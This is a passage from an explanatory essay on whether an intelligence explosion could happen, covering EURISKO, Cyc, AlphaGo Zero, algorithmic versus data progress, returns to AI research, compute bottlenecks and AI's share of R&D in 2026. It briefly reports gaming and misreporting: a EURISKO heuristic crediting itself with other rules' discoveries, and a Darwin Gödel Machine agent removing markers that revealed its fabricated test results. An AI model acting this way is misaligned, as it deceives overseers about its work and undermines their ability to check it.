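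The program found less in other subjects. It spent about 500 hours on mathematics and considered a thousand concepts, 200 of which it judged interesting, but it devised no powerful heuristics specific to the subject. It also had trouble judging its own progress. One heuristic reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced something valuable. To stop this, Lenat had to prevent the program from changing some of its code.

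In terms of Yudkowsky's series, EURISKO's *g* was probably well below 1, since each improvement led to too few others and a person had to keep clearing out the failures. Yudkowsky could say it lacked an insight into its own architecture, while Lenat came to think it lacked knowledge.

### Cyc

In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense in a formal language that a computer could reason with. His staff entered facts that people rarely state because everyone knows them, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. He expected Cyc to eventually contain enough facts to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

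By 2017 Cyc contained about 24.5 million rules and assertions, nearly a hundred times his estimate, and had taken well over a thousand person-years of work. It had some practical uses, including a system that helped hospital researchers search patient records. But it never learned from ordinary text well enough to do without human teachers.

In their 2008 debate, Hanson defended the reasoning behind Cyc, that a machine has to know a lot before it can learn a lot. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his time on the project. Cyc's record favours Yudkowsky on the method, because entering many millions of facts by hand did not produce a general learner. But Cyc's knowledge may have been too small in quantity or in the wrong form, so its record doesn't show that a large stock of knowledge is unimportant. At ten words each, its 24.5 million entries would come to about 245 million words, which is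 tiny by the standards of later systems. People also know much that they cannot put into rules, such as how to recognise a face or tell that a sentence sounds rude.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go with almost no human knowledge. It started with the rules and a neural network (a large set of adjustable numbers, or weights) that made random moves. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from the games of strong human players.

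For each board position, the network estimated how promising each move was and how likely the player was to win. Before each move, a search used these estimates to run 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. The search usually chose better moves than the network alone would have. DeepMind then trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. A better network made the next search better, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

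After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger predecessor, by 89 games to 11. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the debate, because the program played better without the knowledge of Go that humans had built up over centuries.

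Hanson agreed, in his interview with AI Impacts, that AlphaGo was a "lump", a larger advance than smooth progress would have produced. But he thought it was no larger than other lumps in the previous 70 years of computing, and said experienced researchers could list the simplifications that made the problem easier. In Go, for example, both players see the whole board, the rules determine the exact result of every move, and each game ends with a clear winner. AlphaGo Zero also needed a very large stock of experience, which it generated itself. If games averaged 200 moves, its 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move came to about 1.6 trillion simulations.

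Lenat pointed out in 1983 that a discovery program learning from a simulator cannot go beyond the knowledge already in the simulator. He wrote that a program given a simulator based on Newton's physics might find Newton's laws but not Einstein's. This limit did not hold AlphaGo Zero back, because the rules of Go contain everything there is to know about Go. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for medicine or chip manufacturing.

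### The contents of a language model

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and most of that text comes from people. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, is a good example because the institute published its code and training data as well as the finished model. The table gives rough sizes for the version with 32 billion weights.

| Ingredient | Approximate size |
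|---|---|
| Training code | A few megabytes |
| Weights | 32 billion numbers, or 64 gigabytes at two bytes each |
| Training text | 6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 25 terabytes |
| Computation | 10²⁴ operations |

The last figure comes from a standard rule that training takes about six operations per weight per token. Six times 32 billion weights times 6 trillion tokens is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

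The essential part of the code is shorter still. A complete program for training a small model of this general kind takes about 600 lines, though it relies on much longer software libraries. Even a few megabytes is much less than the 75 megabytes Yudkowsky allowed for the genetic instructions for a brain. People who think general intelligence needs only a short method can cite this code as evidence.

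But the code alone cannot answer any questions. The model gets its abilities from the training text, which contains about 4.5 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 34,000 years to read it all. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, about 1/45,000 of that total. People who think intelligence is mostly a stock of knowledge can cite the model's reliance on this text as evidence.

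Comparing the computation used to train Olmo 3 with a brain's does little to settle the question, because estimates of the brain's computation vary widely. Training took about as much computation as a brain does in 38 years on the coarsest estimate in Sandberg and Bostrom's table, 10¹⁵ operations a second, but only as much as a brain does in two weeks on their estimate for a model of individual neurons.

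The text takes up about 400 times as much space as the weights, so the model cannot store it all. It has to learn patterns that apply to many texts, and some of these are general methods, such as how to add numbers or follow an argument. It is less clear how far these methods extend to unfamiliar work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) observed that AI companies were deliberately adding skills to their models, with practice environments for tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He thought a model that learned as humans do would not need this. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubted that models had become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and thought the companies had mainly broadened and improved the data.

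### Is learning from text a partial emulation?

Training on text, like brain emulation, lets engineers copy human abilities without first understanding how those abilities work. But emulation copies the structure of the brain, while training fits a language model's weights to people's writing.

The model therefore fails Zanichelli and colleagues' test for an emulation, which covers internal causes as well as outputs. It also mixes the work of millions of writers rather than reproducing one person, and it learns little about what people do but don't write down. It would be more accurate to call it a partial copy of human culture.

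Language models are mixed evidence for a small seed AI. Their builders did not have to discover how people reason, which supports the idea that a program can gain most of its abilities by learning. But the builders needed a vast body of human writing to train the models, as Hanson's emphasis on culture would suggest.

Learning from people does not necessarily limit a model to the human level. A text may give the result of a long calculation that its writer did on a computer, or report an experimental result that surprised everyone. Predicting such a text reliably would take more than imitating its writer. The training text also contains more than any one writer knows, so a model might combine facts that no person has considered together.

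### A few large changes or many small ones

The record of improvements to language models provides a more direct test. Researchers usually measure an improvement by how much less computation a model needs to reach the same performance, so a method that needs a tenth of the computation is a tenfold gain.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues analysed 103 models that used the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and 127 that did not. They estimated that the Transformer brought a sevenfold gain, about 20 per cent of all progress from better algorithms over nine years, measured on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply. On this estimate, the field's most famous insight equalled less than two years of average progress, which seems to fit Hanson's picture of many small steps.

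Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They removed individual improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much extra computation it needed. Most of the improvements cut computation by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them together predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the older design that the Transformer replaced, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold.

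They then compared the two designs at different sizes. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can compare any word directly with earlier ones. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gave a 352-fold gain. A second change, a better way to divide computation between a larger model and more text, multiplied the gain by 3.7, and all the other changes they included multiplied it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,400-fold, and the first two changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

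This result supports the view that a few insights can bring large gains, but it also suggests that those gains depend on computing power. On small computers the same changes were worth far less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the progress in algorithms might amount to only about a twentyfold gain for a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations. A team in a basement with little computing power could therefore have the right idea but see little benefit from it, and might not even recognise the idea, because tests on small models would not show its value. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect. In 64 training runs on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, standard tests revealed differences between designs that were almost invisible at the scale of academic experiments.

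The figure of 352 is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had only 29 million weights. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal Epoch AI newsletter, notes that their study extrapolates its trend across about five orders of magnitude of computation. The study also did not experiment with training data, which may matter more than either design.

Ho and colleagues returned to the question in December 2025. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), they combined many tests into a single capability score, *C*, and related it to training computation, *F*:

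*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with computation, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computation needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). With their estimates of 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, the factor is about six. The plausible range is wide, from 1 (no progress) to 50, mainly because they could estimate *k* from only three families of models. They had too little data to test whether the gains grow with scale, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts Gundlach and colleagues. Better algorithms and better training text both raise *b*, so the result also cannot separate their effects.

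### How much comes from data

Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data. Epoch AI finds this plausible. Its best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier in 2019. But the two designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Part of it may come from data, since developers now filter text carefully and train models on the output of other models. DistilBERT, an early example of the latter, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of the computation.

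Patel and J. Han tested the idea directly in 2026. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they trained small models on different combinations of published training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Switching from the oldest text to the newest cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and switching from the oldest method to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the gains had multiplied, the total would have been a factor of about 44. Together, the two improvements cut computation by a factor of about 15 over six years, or 1.57 a year, so these gains overlapped too.

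This is weaker evidence for the large-stock view than it first appears, because most of the newer collections are selections from the same scrape of the web, and much of the gain came from choosing better pages. A good method for choosing pages is itself an insight that can be stated briefly. The experiment also used small models and fairly easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han suspect that selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost anything. They also think better designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit their comparison leaves out because it holds the amount of computation fixed.

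For the most capable models, computation has increased more than algorithms have improved. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. The computation used for the best model rose almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computation. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to computation. Techniques mattered more for smaller models. Among major developers, the computation needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold in about two years.

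The large-stock view predicts that more input will bring more ability, and Mertens and colleagues found that it did. But their measure of input multiplies a model's size by the amount of text it learned from, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from extra knowledge. They also tested ability with a wide range of exam questions, on which knowing more directly raises the score. A test of how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar task might have given a different result.

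### Training without human-written problems

If models could improve by inventing their own exercises, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go, they might need less human material. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with programming problems, which one model both sets and solves. The model may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to check the answer. Training rewards the model for solving problems and for setting ones it can solve only some of the time.

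The method improved scores on standard tests of programming and mathematics without using any problems written by people. The average gains were 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for starting models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights that already specialised in code. More capable starting models gained more, as a self-improving process would require.

However, "zero" refers only to the exercises. *Absolute Zero* began with a pretrained language model from the Qwen2.5 family, which had already learned from up to 18 trillion tokens and could write programs and solve many mathematical problems. Training on the exercises made the model more likely to use these abilities well, and may have added new ones.

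Training by trial and error works only if some trials succeed, so it depends on how capable the starting model is. If a model gets a problem right once in a hundred attempts, a hundred attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success to learn from. If it gets the problem right once in a billion attempts, the chance is about one in ten million. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because every finished game of Go has a winner, whereas a random string of characters is almost never a useful program.

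Lenat's remark about simulators applies here. Running a program shows what the program does, but it can't show how a patient will respond to a drug. Self-made exercises should therefore help most in programming and mathematics. That still matters for a seed AI, which needs programming more than medicine. But AI research also involves choosing experiments and waiting for their results, which is slower than checking a line of code.

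### What would count against each view

The clearest evidence against the large-stock view would be a model that learned from about as many words as a child hears and then picked up unfamiliar jobs as easily as a person does. Its training text would have to exclude anything written by larger models, which could pass on knowledge condensed from trillions of words. It would also count against the large-stock view if a single change of method greatly improved many unrelated abilities using the same text and computation.

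Hanson told AI Impacts that he could change his view of intelligence if he saw large single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence that human brains differ in important ways from other primates' brains in their design. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the Transformer is a good candidate for such an innovation. Hanson could reply that its advantage over the LSTM was modest until companies spent far more on computers and data.

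The few-insights view would lose support if years of research into new methods brought only small gains with fixed data and computation, and models became competent only at tasks people had given them practice in. Patel's observation about web browsers and Excel fits that pattern, but it isn't strong evidence because a company may buy training data only because that is the quickest way to improve its next product.

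Some people close to the field expect new ideas to matter more from now on. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs his own company, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026. If he is right, researchers will probably find methods that learn much more from the same data. If they don't, AI may need large amounts of new data for each kind of work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, and concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

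## Can automated AI research speed itself up?

If AI needs new ideas more than new data, its progress depends heavily on who finds them. AI systems already do part of AI research. Once they do most of it, each improvement might bring the next one sooner. Yudkowsky illustrated this in the 1990s with a series of doublings in computer speed, each taking less time than the one before, which Chalmers later described.

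In the email debate among Finney and colleagues, Hanson called this the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, but he could not make it fit the historical record. The world's population had tripled since 1930, yet the time computers took to double in speed had not fallen proportionally. He also doubted that hiring twice as many computer engineers the following year would halve the doubling time. He thought this was because people make the easiest improvements first. Better computers had made engineers more capable for decades, but chips had also become harder to design, so they did not improve any faster.

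Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the series as an introduction to positive feedback, and agreed that nothing justified endless doublings. Damien Sullivan pointed out in the same exchange that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why this would give exponential growth, but not why it would become explosive.

Later figures support Hanson's explanation but weaken his conclusion. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping chip density doubling at its usual rate took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The research force therefore doubled about four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, or about five times for each doubling of researchers. If the chips had been doing the research, so that the research force doubled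 whenever chip density did, progress would have accelerated even though each improvement was getting harder. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes the general case, in which progress speeds up because the work done in a given time grows faster than the work each improvement needs.

### A formula for the feedback loop

Economists compare these two rates with a formula that Charles Jones developed in 1995 for technology in general. Applied to AI software, it is

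d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of software, which doubles when an AI needs half as much compute to reach the same ability.
- *R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) shows how well researchers work in parallel. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) shows how quickly improvements get harder to find. If it is 0, a fixed team improves software by the same percentage every year. If it is 1, the team adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.
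- *c* is a constant.

If AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed, doubling *A* lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of software is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller.

The returns to research, *r* = λ/β, is roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth speeds up if *r* is above 1, stays exponential if *r* is 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

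The table shows how much this matters, assuming that β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 39 months | 15 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 52 days | 35 months |
| 1.9 | 0.54 | 16 hours | 13 months |

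Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At an *r* of 1.2, the formula gives unlimited improvement after 46 months, which is impossible because even perfect software needs some computing power. The formula could still be a good guide to the first few doublings.

The formula is a poor guide once research has to wait for something, such as a training run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that training a leading model can take three months or more, so a doubling in 16 hours is hard to imagine. Developers could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much progress they could make that way. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) adds that the formula sets no limit on how much research can go on at once, so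 with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in five minutes.

Ho and Whitfill also object that the formula includes the number of researchers but not their intelligence. Unlimited copies of a weak model such as GPT-2 would do little for AI research. An AI twice as intelligent might be worth far more than two copies of the old one, which would raise *r*. But intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than software efficiency, which would lower *r* if researchers are trying to increase intelligence itself.

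The returns to research may also fall as software approaches its limits. Suppose *r* starts at 1.5 and falls steadily to zero over ten tenfold improvements in software efficiency. The acceleration would end when *r* dropped below 1, after a little more than three of those improvements, and software would by then be about 2,000 times as efficient as at the start.

A fast Singularity may not even need an *r* above 1 if automation begins with a large jump in research effort, as in Shulman's emulation scenario. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, whereas such companies now employ thousands. If the jump cut the first doubling from six months to six days, then even at an *r* of 0.7, the first ten doublings would take about six months and the next ten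 about four years. Each doubling would take longer than the last, but the first six months would still look like an explosion to anyone living through them.

### Estimates of *r*

AI has not yet done all the research, so the estimates of *r* come from the years when people did it. If research effort and software both grow at steady rates, the formula gives *r* as the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

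Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, applied this method to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of *r* were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty was large enough that values above and below 1 were both plausible. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. The assumptions behind the table above also give 18 months for an *r* of 1.5.

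Counting papers is a weak way to measure research effort. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", which are used in language models but were inspired by work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it made up about that share of research spending. With software improving threefold a year, *r* comes to about 0.96.

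This estimate has the opposite fault, because it leaves out the academic research that OpenAI drew on. That research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did. If so, total research effort grew more slowly than the estimate assumes, and the true *r* is higher.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put *r* at 1. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. The figure for research effort is rough, but the one for software efficiency may matter more. Published estimates of annual software progress range from 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, for the initial training of the largest models) to tenfold (Epoch AI's best guess for all improvements together). If research effort still triples, the lower estimate would make *r* about 0.8 and the higher one about 2.1. Whether the formula predicts an explosion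 therefore depends on which estimate of recent progress is used.

### More researchers, same computers

All these figures assume that more research labour is enough. But AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes compute. If hardware is fixed, a growing number of AI researchers must share the same chips.

Economists describe this with another formula. If labour *L* and compute *K* carry equal weight, research output is

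*F* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) shows how easily one can replace the other. Let *L*, *K* and *F* all equal 1 today. If ρ is −1, the formula becomes 2/(1/*L* + 1/*K*). Ten times as much labour raises output to 1.8, and a thousand times as much raises it to 1.998. Unlimited labour could only double it. Once output is close to that ceiling, better software no longer adds to research effort, and a high *r* cannot keep the process accelerating.

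Limited compute could in principle prevent software progress from accelerating endlessly and still let it become very fast. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers a ρ of −0.2. Unlimited labour would then raise the speed of software progress to about 30 times today's, but no further. At that speed, ten years of progress at today's pace would take four months.

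If ρ is exactly 0, there is no ceiling, but extra labour counts only in proportion to its share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, which divides all their estimates of *r* by three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and the estimate for OpenAI falls to about 0.3. On this assumption, software alone would not cause an explosion.

The only direct attempt to measure how well labour can replace compute gave two incompatible answers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examined what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought as wages and the price of compute changed between 2014 and 2024, using 27 company-years of data. It expressed the result as an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ). Labour can replace compute without limit if σ is above 1, but only up to a ceiling if σ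 is below 1.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. Whitfill and Wu estimated from this that σ was 2.58, which means labour and compute can replace each other easily.

They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. As the largest models grew, near-full-size experiments became more expensive relative to wages, but the companies still shifted their spending towards them, which suggests that researchers could not do without them. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

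If σ is below 1, software progress can accelerate indefinitely only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible, because it would allow a fixed number of human researchers to cause an explosion on their own.

Neither answer deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of possible full-size experiments constant in their data, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same every year, but nobody has shown that it did.

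The two versions differ over how large an experiment must be. If researchers can test an idea on a small model and predict how it will work on a large one, they can run more tests on the same computers as software improves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* notes that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, and suggests that they could continue to do so. But if a useful test has to be nearly as large as the latest model, better algorithms do not let a laboratory run more tests, because they make the latest model more powerful by the same factor as they make the test more efficient.

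Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important algorithms helped mainly at large scale. This suggests that small tests can mislead, and that fixed hardware could stop progress in a second way. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of two numbers, the level of algorithms and training compute itself. If compute is 100, raising algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising them further to 1,000 adds nothing. AI researchers could keep discovering better algorithms, but these would bring no benefit until someone built more computers.

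Freezing the hardware would also remove one of the causes of recent progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. On that assumption, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep AI progressing at its present rate.

### Work that only people can do

AI may also automate research unevenly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two benefits of better technology. It reduces the computing power AI needs, so the same computers do more research, and it lets AI take over tasks that previously only people could do. The model treats research tasks as complements, so doing more of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. A million AI programmers would be of limited use if every project still had to wait for a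 person to decide what to build.

Tasks that people still have to do limit the speed of research, just as slow laboratory tests would limit fast emulations. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only while the human share of the work keeps shrinking, and the last few tasks to be automated matter most. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes these bottlenecks. They also say there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold research back.

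Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because its model Claude produced so much code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AI could review the code too, but the company would then have to trust one AI system to catch another's mistakes.

### Systems that improve part of themselves

Programs that help improve themselves already exist, and they are more capable than Lenat's EURISKO. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, language models propose changes to a computer program, and an automatic test scores each new version. The system keeps the best versions and gives them to the models to change further. AlphaEvolve sped up a piece of code used to train Google's Gemini models, the same family that proposed the change. Whitfill and Wu report that its discoveries reduced training time by 1 per cent.

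This feedback loop is real but weak, because finishing training runs 1 per cent sooner will hardly help researchers find the next improvement any faster. People also chose the problem and wrote the test, and the system did not change the models' weights during the search.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues also described in 2025, can alter more of itself. It is a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it edit files and run programs. It makes a change to itself and then tests the result, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove beforehand that a change was worthwhile. The system keeps a collection of earlier agents, picks one to modify its own code, and adds the new agent to the collection if it still works. After 80 rounds, the best score on a test of repairing real software had risen from 20 to 50 per cent.

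The agents gained better tools for editing files and began comparing several possible solutions. The language model and the rule for choosing which agent to modify stayed the same. The system therefore got better at using a model that other people had built. One agent also removed the markers that let the researchers detect when it had made up test results, much as one of EURISKO's rules had gained false credit for other rules' discoveries.

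Improving only one part of a system tends to produce a burst of growth that fades. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which a model depends on two algorithms and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half of the compute, making one infinitely efficient only halves the total compute. A single part may also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses a chip at half of its maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

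AI is likely to help most with work that a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster. A new model design is harder to check, because the developer may have to train a large model to find out whether the design is better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI could speed up progress in coding, mathematics and algorithms well before it speeds up work that is harder to test.

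### How much research AI did in 2026

Public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Most of it comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the available information as patchy, almost entirely voluntary, and not enough to forecast how automation will develop.

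AI systems do much more of the work than they used to. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of both companies, report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic also estimates that AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. The company used its own models to make these estimates, so they depend partly on how well AI can judge AI.

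Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. AI may have written code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, or taken over tasks that were not slowing research down. Anthropic also reported that the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If writing code had taken half of a project's time and became eight times as fast, the project would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

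The quality of research done by AI is also uneven. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that thought of research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. But they also note that GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model, fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Models are improving at judgement as well as coding. In an Anthropic comparison of decisions about what a research project should do next, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025.

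In surveys, technical workers told METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and researchers at Anthropic reported a gain of about fourfold. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them, though they believed the tools had made them faster. METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic survey, part of a risk report from February 2026, and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and question framing. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

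Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated whether the feedback loop was already strong enough to keep accelerating on its own. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on Ho and colleagues' combined score. On past trends, a 1 per cent improvement in software adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. With *r* at 1, growth accelerates only if those 0.065 points increase research effort by more than 1 per cent, which is equivalent to about 15 per cent for a whole point.

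Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If Anthropic's researchers really became four times as productive over that interval, each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

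The conclusion depends heavily on its inputs. If software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point. A fourfold gain in productivity would then be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it applies to people's work, which is only part of what research needs. A twofold gain would give about 4 per cent a point, which is below both thresholds.

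Chan and colleagues also say that automation has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They base this on Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

Forecasters surveyed by METR in August 2025 thought it unlikely that the growth of effective compute, which combines hardware and software, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave it 8 per cent. They made these forecasts before most of the automation described here. A tripling would be a modest acceleration compared with the tenfold increase that Chan and colleagues calculate for a fully automated laboratory.

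The most useful missing figure is the share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the starting share was at most 1 per cent and may have been far lower. If the final share is large, OpenAI's research effort has recently grown much faster than the threefold a year in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, and software should start to improve faster. If software doesn't improve faster, either the returns to research are lower than they assumed or people and experiments are holding up the extra AI labour.

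## How much of the physical economy must come along?

Suppose AI research speeds itself up, and within a year one company has software far more capable than any person. Factories would still be making what they made before. To change the world quickly, the software has to get things built, tested and adopted. It may also need new machines to keep improving itself.

Bostrom and More disagreed about how long this would take in the 1998 discussion. Bostrom thought superintelligence would quickly lead to molecular manufacturing, an advanced form of nanotechnology, which would make it easy to build computers more powerful than a brain. More expected delays and predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would also have to run experiments, wait for the results and work mostly at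 the pace of large organisations. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised their work enough to become visibly more productive.

More's and Bostrom's positions are closer than they look. More made an exception for a world that already had advanced nanotechnology and robots. Bostrom accepted that without molecular manufacturing, a superintelligence would not turn the Earth into a giant computer within days. They disagreed mainly about how long a superintelligence starting with existing laboratories would take to build the first machine that can assemble molecules to order, and neither gave a figure.

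In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly expanded on More's point about experiments. He used "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that nobody could learn how the body ages by reading every scientific paper, because the papers do not contain enough facts. Cells work at their own speed, so experiments on them take days, months or years. Simulations can run faster than real cells only by leaving something out, and researchers must then do slow experiments to find out whether the omission matters.

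Kelly argues that experiments can only be so short, but a project could still finish sooner by needing fewer of them. Suppose a new drug needs 20 consecutive six-month rounds of testing, which take ten years. An AI that chose its experiments better might need only five rounds, or two and a half years. If it tested a hundred candidates at once, it might need only two rounds and finish in a year, but it could never finish in less than the six months that one round takes. Kelly himself expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, and denies only that the results would be instant.

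He goes too far when he says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. Einstein based special relativity on equations and measurements that other physicists had known for years. Medicine is also an especially slow case. Molecules can react in a tiny fraction of a second, so a molecular manufacturing project would probably spend most of its time building instruments, not waiting for reactions.

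### Machines that make themselves

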